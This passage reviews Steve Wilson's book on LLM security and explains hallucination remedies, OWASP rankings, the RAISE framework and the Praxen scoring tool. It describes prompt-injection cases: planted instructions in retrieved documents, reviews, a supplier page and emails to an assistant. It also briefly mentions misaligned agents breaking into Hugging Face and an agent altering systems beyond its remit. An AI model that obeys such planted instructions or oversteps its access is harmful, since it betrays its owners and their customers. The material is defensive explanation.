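This can go wrong at several points. The search may return last year's policy, or the page on refunds for cancelled flights. Even with the right passage, the model may misread an exception in it. Kalai and colleagues point out that the usual scoring used in training still rewards a model for guessing when the search finds nothing useful. They add that search may not help with miscalculation, so a model could quote a 90-day limit correctly and then miscount the days.

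RAG gives attackers another way in. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) explains that a hostile instruction in the document store affects every later conversation that retrieves it. Links to sources are also useful only if people follow them. Air Canada's chatbot linked to the correct policy, but Moffatt relied on the chatbot's wrong answer, and a tribunal held the airline liable.

### The other remedies

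Narrowing the task is probably the most dependable remedy, because it reduces both the errors and the harm they do. In an interview for AI or Not, Wilson gives his own example, the copilot that Exabeam added to its security product in 2024. Exabeam's older software sifts billions of log entries and picks out suspicious behaviour. The LLM receives only a few kilobytes about one incident and explains it in plain English, for example by saying that an employee has logged in from an unusual computer and location. Wilson says it doesn't hallucinate very often, though he gives no rate. He also recommends LLMs for brainstorming, where an invented idea may be welcome. In the same interview he advised against using them for complex reasoning. That advice is now out of date, as he expected it to be within a year or two.

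Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on specialised material. Wilson suggests that a model fine-tuned on legal textbooks would have better intuition about legal questions and hallucinate less, but the evidence is mixed. Kalai and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on new information at first lowered the hallucination rate and later raised it. Fine-tuning also doesn't give the model sources to consult when it answers, so it is better for teaching the language and habits of a field than facts that change.

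Step-by-step reasoning helps when the model has the information it needs but answers too quickly. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered two or three in each of ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason before answering, spelled the word out letter by letter and correctly counted one. Reasoning can't supply a fact the model never learned, such as a person's birthday.

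Developers can learn from user feedback about mistakes they didn't anticipate, but only after somebody has noticed them, and people who trust an answer too much are the least likely to report it. Moffatt did complain, but had already paid full fare for two flights by February 2023, when an Air Canada employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and noted the problem so that the airline could correct it.

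Wilson also wants developers to tell users what the system can't do and how certain its answers are. Schwartz might have behaved differently if he had understood that ChatGPT could invent a case. A general notice that "AI can make mistakes" is weak because it appears beside both right and wrong answers, and people soon stop noticing it. Developers help users more by saying which questions the system doesn't cover, or by having it decline to answer when its confidence is low. After *Moffatt*, a company would be unwise to assume that a disclaimer shifts responsibility to the customer.

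### How far the problem has shrunk since 2024

Language models have no single hallucination rate, because the rate depends on how hard the questions are, whether the model can search the web, and whether it may decline to answer. Models have improved greatly and many now search by default, so the rate on everyday questions has very probably fallen, but putting a percentage on the fall would be misleading.

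A comparison that OpenAI released alongside the paper by Kalai and colleagues shows how a test that counts only correct answers can favor a model that gives more false ones. OpenAI's older model, o4-mini, answered nearly all of a set of hard factual questions, getting 24% right and 75% wrong. GPT-5-thinking-mini, released a few months later in 2025, declined to answer 52% of the same questions, got 22% right and got 26% wrong.

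People still encounter hallucinations. DeLong (2026), in *Please*, complains of a chatbot that listed a non-existent second volume of a fantasy series and gave its plot, then a week later described a largely imaginary wartime Europe. In May 2026 Willison reprinted a *New York Times* editors' note correcting a quotation that the newspaper had taken from an AI tool. The quotation had the Canadian politician Pierre Poilievre calling politicians who changed allegiances turncoats, which he had not done in that speech. These anecdotes don't show how common hallucination is. The newspaper's error also suggests a drawback of better models, since people check less when the answers are usually right.

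### What became of overreliance on the OWASP list

In the 2025 edition of its list, OWASP replaced overreliance with "Misinformation" in ninth place and described overreliance as a related issue that makes misinformation worse. It kept its advice to check output against outside sources and to label AI-generated content clearly, and it added training for users. The new name was arguably worse for developers, because it drew attention to the model's output, which they only partly control, and away from the trust that their design encourages in users.

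Misinformation rose to seventh in the 2026 edition of OWASP's list. OWASP compared its volunteers' votes with 7,714 recorded incidents, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify, and gave the votes three-quarters of the weight. Invicti, a security company, reports that the gap between the two rankings was widest for misinformation, which was near the bottom in the votes but near the top in the incident data.

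That is good support for Wilson's decision to give the subject a full chapter, though the data has limits. Counts from public databases can't measure how often models are wrong, and they miss anything unreported. OWASP itself argues that prompt injection is underrepresented in the records because companies work hard to stop it.

The 2026 entry also extends overreliance from people to software. Infosecurity Magazine summarizes the entry as treating misinformation as output credible enough to influence a human decision, an automated workflow or an agent's action. Invicti gives the example of an assistant that reviews a company's code, hallucinates a vulnerability and files an urgent ticket. An engineer then spends three hours looking for a fault that doesn't exist. If the assistant also had excessive agency, it might change a working system to fix the nonexistent fault before any engineer saw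 the ticket.

In a statement on OWASP's new edition, Wilson repeated his advice to design for the model's failures. The edition's recommended controls include verifying a claim before acting on it. The assistant in Invicti's example could run a test to reproduce the vulnerability and file a ticket only if the test succeeds.

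## The RAISE framework and how practitioners judged the book

Wilson ends with a framework because some companies had reacted to the dangers on the OWASP list by deploying nothing. He told ITSPmagazine that doing nothing was the biggest risk, and compared such companies to one in 1997 that refused to build a website until someone had worked out secure online payment. Some early websites did lose their customers' card numbers, but staying off the internet wasn't realistic. The comparison is a little unfair to cautious companies, because it relies on hindsight about the web and because a company can hold back one risky application without rejecting LLMs altogether.

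Wilson's answer is the RAISE framework (Responsible Artificial Intelligence Software Engineering), which takes up the last chapter. He opens the chapter with Spider-Man, who learns from his uncle's death that great power brings great responsibility. The framework has six steps: limit the domain, balance the knowledge base, implement zero trust, manage the supply chain, build an AI red team, and monitor continuously. For example, suppose an online clothes shop wants a chatbot that gives fashion advice.

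### Limiting the domain and balancing the knowledge base

Limiting the domain means deciding what the application is for and having it refuse everything else. In *Red-Teaming And Safeguards For LLM Apps*, a What's the BUZZ? interview from the day the book launched, Wilson says this step comes first on the book's checklist and is more a job for product managers than for engineers. His example is a bot that helps calculate taxes. Telling it to answer only tax questions is much easier than listing every subject it should avoid, and adds little to the cost of running it.

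The shop's chatbot would discuss clothes, sizes and stock, but decline to write essays or interpret medical symptoms. This restriction reduces both hallucination and the kind of misuse that embarrassed the Chevrolet dealer. However, the chatbot will also turn away some reasonable questions. For example, it might not tell a customer whether a coat is warm enough for Oslo in February, because the question is partly about the weather.

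An instruction to stay on topic is also only text, and a prompt injection may override it. Praxen's free tool for scoring AI agents on Wilson's six steps therefore checks for limits in the code as well as in the prompt, according to its documentation, *The RAISE Framework*. If a chatbot has no tool for issuing refunds, no prompt can make it issue one. Some teams instead fine-tune a model to narrow its scope, but Cisco's *AI security reference architectures* warns that this can break the safeguards the model's developer built in, so the team has to retest it.

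Wilson has since softened this advice slightly. In ReversingLabs' *Building Secure AI*, an interview from early 2026, he says some of what he wrote about tight scoping was "a little bit of an artifact" of early models, which could take in only a small amount of text at once. He still recommends giving a model a narrow job, because few companies need their product to answer questions about everything.

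Balancing the knowledge base means giving the model only enough information to answer well. The model hallucinates if it has too little and can leak more if it has too much. The shop's chatbot needs the catalogue, size charts and returns policy, which it could fetch through RAG. A customer's past orders would also help, because somebody who kept a medium and returned a large probably wants a medium. The chatbot doesn't need card details or home addresses.

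Customer reviews are harder because they can contain advice shoppers want, such as "Runs small, order a size up", but can also carry an indirect prompt injection. The shop could ask reviewers to tick "runs small", "true to size" or "runs large" and give the chatbot only the totals. The chatbot would lose the detail in the written reviews, and somebody would still have to keep the size charts up to date.

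### Zero trust and the supply chain

Under zero trust, the team checks what enters and leaves the model and restricts what it can do. For the fashion chatbot, the shop's ordinary software should insert every price, so the model can't invent a discount. A filter can also stop any reply that contains a card number or computer code, since fashion advice needs neither. These checks add some delay and occasionally block a good answer, such as one containing a long product code that looks like a card number.

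The supply chain includes the model, the data behind it, and the software and tools around it. At the book's launch, Wilson told What's the BUZZ? that this risk had been near the bottom of the first OWASP list (it was actually fifth) because it was still hypothetical. Since then, he said, researchers had found thousands of poisoned models on Hugging Face, and organisations as large as Intel and Meta had lost control of their accounts there. According to the summary of an earlier interview, Resilient Cyber's *S6E29*, he discussed why the AI supply chain was still a "dumpster fire".

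One basic tool for this step is a bill of materials, a list of a program's components and their versions. A machine-learning bill of materials (ML-BOM) adds the models and the datasets used to train them. CycloneDX, an OWASP standard for such lists, has covered machine learning since 2023. The shop's list might include the exact version of its model, the program that searches the catalogue, and a plugin that recognises clothes in customers' photos. If the plugin's maker announces that somebody tampered with one version, the shop can find out within minutes whether it uses that one.

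The list doesn't show whether the components are safe. Wilson told ReversingLabs that nobody knows how to scan a model for vulnerabilities, so users have to decide whether they trust its source. That is somewhat too strong, since scanners can find malicious code in a model's file, but they can't reliably find a backdoor in what the model has learned. At Exabeam, Wilson rents Google's Gemini in Google's cloud because he expects Google to manage its supply chain better than he could. This is sensible for most companies, but it leaves the most important entry in the bill of materials almost blank, because the customer can't inspect Gemini's training data.

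Training data can cause problems even when nobody has tampered with it. The same interview covers a case from the book in which Stanford researchers found illegal material in a huge collection of images used to train image generators. Developers who had used the collection then had to work out how this affected their models. With an ML-BOM, they would at least have known which models were affected.

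Smaller components can be riskier than the model because almost anyone can publish them. When Wilson set up OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs continuously, he needed a browser plugin and found four identical-looking ones from different publishers in Google's Chrome store. Some had plenty of stars and downloads. After some research, he concluded that the only one that worked properly came bundled with OpenClaw and wasn't in the store. A company that allows only vetted components avoids this problem, but someone has to vet them, and developers have to wait.

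### The red team and monitoring

A conventional penetration test looks for known kinds of technical weakness. Wilson wants an AI red team to look beyond these and to test safety as well as security. The shop's red team would try to get the chatbot to reveal another customer's orders. It would also check that the chatbot doesn't recommend crash dieting to a teenager who wants to fit into a dress.

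These tests are awkward to write because an LLM may answer the same question differently each time, so a tester can't just compare its reply with one correct answer. On ITSPmagazine, Wilson mentions Garak, an open-source tool that lets testers write more flexible test cases. He would give the work to a company's application security team before its data scientists, who often have little security experience. A company without such a team can pay outsiders through HackerOne, which runs programmes that reward hackers for reporting flaws. OWASP (2025) has since published a red teaming guide.

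Wilson told What's the BUZZ? that when Exabeam added its copilot, even basic red teaming made it fail very easily at first. But the team has to repeat the exercise whenever it changes the model, the prompt or the tools, and finding no flaws doesn't prove that there are none. For a fashion chatbot with no access to customers' accounts, a few days' work with a free tool may be enough. According to Praxen's documentation, not every agent needs a dedicated red team.

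Monitoring catches some of what testing missed. The team logs what the application does in enough detail to reconstruct an incident, and someone has to review the logs and investigate anything unusual. Wilson gives ReversingLabs two examples of warning signs: an agent that processes ten times as many tokens as it did the day before, and one that logs into an application it has never used. A tenfold jump at the clothes shop could mean that an attacker is running up its bill, that students are using the chatbot to do their homework, or that the summer sale has started.

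Monitoring can also create a risk, because the chatbot's logs contain whatever customers typed, including their measurements and perhaps their worries about their bodies. The shop has to protect this information, restrict who can read it, and delete it when it is no longer needed.

### Whether RAISE reduces incidents

Wilson told SecureW2 in August 2026 that RAISE had "survived pretty well". Nobody appears to have tested whether teams that follow it have fewer incidents than teams that don't.

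The closest thing to a test is Praxen, which Exabeam released in June 2026. According to SiliconANGLE's *Exabeam launches Praxen, an open-source tool to verify AI agent behavior* (2026), a developer first specifies what an agent may do, what it may access and where it must stop. Praxen then compares this with the agent's actual tools, settings and environment. It scores the agent from 0 to 5 on each RAISE step and combines the six scores, weighting zero trust at 25% and the others at 15% each.

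Suppose the fashion chatbot gets 4 for its domain, 3 for its knowledge base, 2 for zero trust, 3 for its supply chain, 0 for red teaming and 2 for monitoring. Its overall score is:

0.15 × (4 + 3 + 3 + 0 + 2) + 0.25 × 2 = 2.3

That puts it between "partial" and "established" on Praxen's scale. Praxen also reports the six scores separately because, as its documentation warns, a good average can hide a missing control. The warning is right, but the documentation illustrates it with an agent that scores 4.0 overall and 0 for zero trust. Such an agent could score at most 3.75.

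Praxen's developers check it against twelve agents. They expect FinBot, a deliberately insecure agent, to score between 0.3 and 0.9, and OpenHands, a serious coding agent, to score between 1.7 and 2.5. Praxen can therefore distinguish a very bad agent from a decent one, but it is less reliable for finer comparisons because the scoring relies partly on an LLM, and two scans of the same agent typically differ by up to 0.3 to 0.5 points.

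The result also depends on which files Praxen scans. Praxen's *Sweep Analysis Report* (2026) gives Sweep, an agent that turns bug reports into code, a score of 1.30. The developers note that the score drops to about 0.9 if the scan includes the files with Sweep's worst flaws.

None of this shows that agents with higher scores cause less harm. Researchers could find out by scoring a large number of agents and following them for a year. Until then, the case for RAISE depends on the reasons for each step. The reasons are strongest for limiting what the model can access, because that contains the damage whatever goes wrong.

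### Endorsements, reviews and an award

Exabeam (2024) announced the book with six enthusiastic endorsements. Sherri Douville, chief executive of the medical technology company Medigram, called Wilson "the father of LLM Security". The announcement came out on publication day, so the endorsers had presumably seen the manuscript.

Several of the people quoted had ties to Wilson. Sandy Dunn had worked in his OWASP project and written the first draft of its *LLM AI Cybersecurity & Governance Checklist* (2024). Chris Hughes had interviewed him for Resilient Cyber before the book came out. Marten Mickos was chief executive of HackerOne, the company whose red teaming Wilson recommended in his launch-day interview. In 2026, SiliconANGLE quoted Douville, an early user of Praxen, praising it. Publishers often get endorsements from people an author knows, but the quotations are weak evidence of the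 book's quality.

Wilson's employer, Exabeam, also has a commercial interest in his advice. It now sells monitoring for AI agents, and monitoring is the last step of RAISE. In its announcement, Exabeam credits Wilson with over 25 years of experience in cybersecurity and AI, but he told ReversingLabs that, unlike many people who give such interviews, he does not have decades of experience in cybersecurity.

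Help Net Security published a very favourable review in March 2025. The reviewer praises Wilson for explaining how attacks work as well as listing them, and calls the book a "must-read" for security professionals. The reviewer finds no faults and doesn't mention RAISE, so the review is little help in judging the framework.

Vikas Singh Yadav, a cybersecurity leader, was more critical in his LinkedIn review, which AppSec Adventures' *A CISO's Guide to Securing LLMs* summarises. He considers the book essential for chief information security officers, but would have liked practical exercises and some coverage of agents and the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting models to tools. He suggests reading the book alongside other guides, including the checklist that Dunn drafted.

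Yadav is right about exercises, since a reader can finish the chapter on red teams without having attacked anything. In the launch-day interview, Wilson recommended Gandalf, an online game from the security company Lakera in which players practise attacking an LLM. Similar exercises would have suited the book well.

Wilson's author biographies, including IT Revolution's *Steve Wilson*, say that Cyber Defense Magazine named the book the best "Cutting Edge Cybersecurity Book". They don't say who chose the winner or which books it beat, so the award is weak evidence of the book's quality.

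Ordinary readers were less impressed than the endorsers. By November 2026 the book had 45 ratings on Goodreads, averaging about 3.7 out of 5. Twenty-seven readers gave it four or five stars, six gave it two, and nobody gave it one. Only seven wrote reviews. One liked the many clear examples and compared the style to Adam Shostack's book on threat modelling. Another, Özgür, found the coverage "very generic" and thought it might suit newcomers better. They could both be right, because Wilson wrote for readers in several fields, and a chapter that is new to a software developer may be familiar to someone who attacks LLMs for a living. In September 2026 a reader called KAlday called the book "out of date, but a solid and fun read", and enjoyed the chapter on films.

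### What Wilson said about agents, then and later

Yadav's complaint about agents is only partly fair. Excessive agency, the danger of giving a model too much freedom, is one of the book's main themes. In 2024 Wilson told ITSPmagazine that LLM applications fell into three overlapping classes: chatbots, copilots that work with a user's own data, and agents. On launch day he warned What's the BUZZ? that people were moving "straight from sales chat bot to medical application and financial trader". He thought few of them understood what this would mean for security.

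Wilson couldn't have covered the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released two months after the book came out. But the book also lacks many of the details needed by readers building agents that delegate work to each other, remember things between tasks and pick up new tools as they go, though those readers will find its principles useful.

OWASP has since filled in much of that detail. According to *LLM security, the 2026 working playbook for enterprise AI* (Braidwood, 2026), OWASP published a document on threats to agents in February 2025 and a separate top ten for agents that December. Wilson told ReversingLabs that the newer list concentrates on problems like goal hijacking, in which an attacker changes an agent's goal. For example, the clothes shop might have an agent that reorders popular items. If the agent reads a supplier's web page containing a hidden instruction, it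 could start buying everything from that supplier, whatever the price.

The agent list also returned to an old problem, badly designed plugins. Volunteers wrote an entry on them for the first OWASP list after seeing the plugins OpenAI had introduced for ChatGPT. OpenAI later dropped the plugins, and OWASP dropped the entry. Wilson says the risk has now returned "in spades" with MCP and with skills, small packages of instructions and code that people share for agents to use.

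Wilson has changed his approach more than his defence of RAISE suggests. He now says that he wrote the original OWASP list from an application security viewpoint, and that this is "completely insufficient" for agents. He prefers to call them digital workers, and he adapts the categories companies use for insider threats. In place of malicious employees, negligent employees and stolen passwords, he lists agents that malfunction, agents that are misaligned (trained or built in a way that doesn't quite match what their owners wanted) and agents that an outsider has subverted. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face fit the misaligned category well.

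He applies these ideas to his OpenClaw assistant. He bought a separate computer for it and gave it its own Google account, so it never had his passwords. It can read his calendar but not change it, and it arranges meetings by sending invitations to him and the other person.

This arrangement limits the damage the assistant can do, but the assistant could still leak information. It reads messages from strangers, can see Wilson's calendar and can write to people outside the company, so a stranger could email it an instruction to send back a list of Wilson's meetings for the week. Wilson could prevent this by letting the assistant see only when he is free or busy. That is all it needs to book a meeting, though it would be less useful in preparing him for one.

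In September 2026 O'Reilly was still selling the book's September 2024 edition, and the only later version appears to be an audiobook from May 2025. When ReversingLabs asked Wilson what a second version would need to cover, he didn't announce one, and told readers of the original OWASP list to read the list for agents next.
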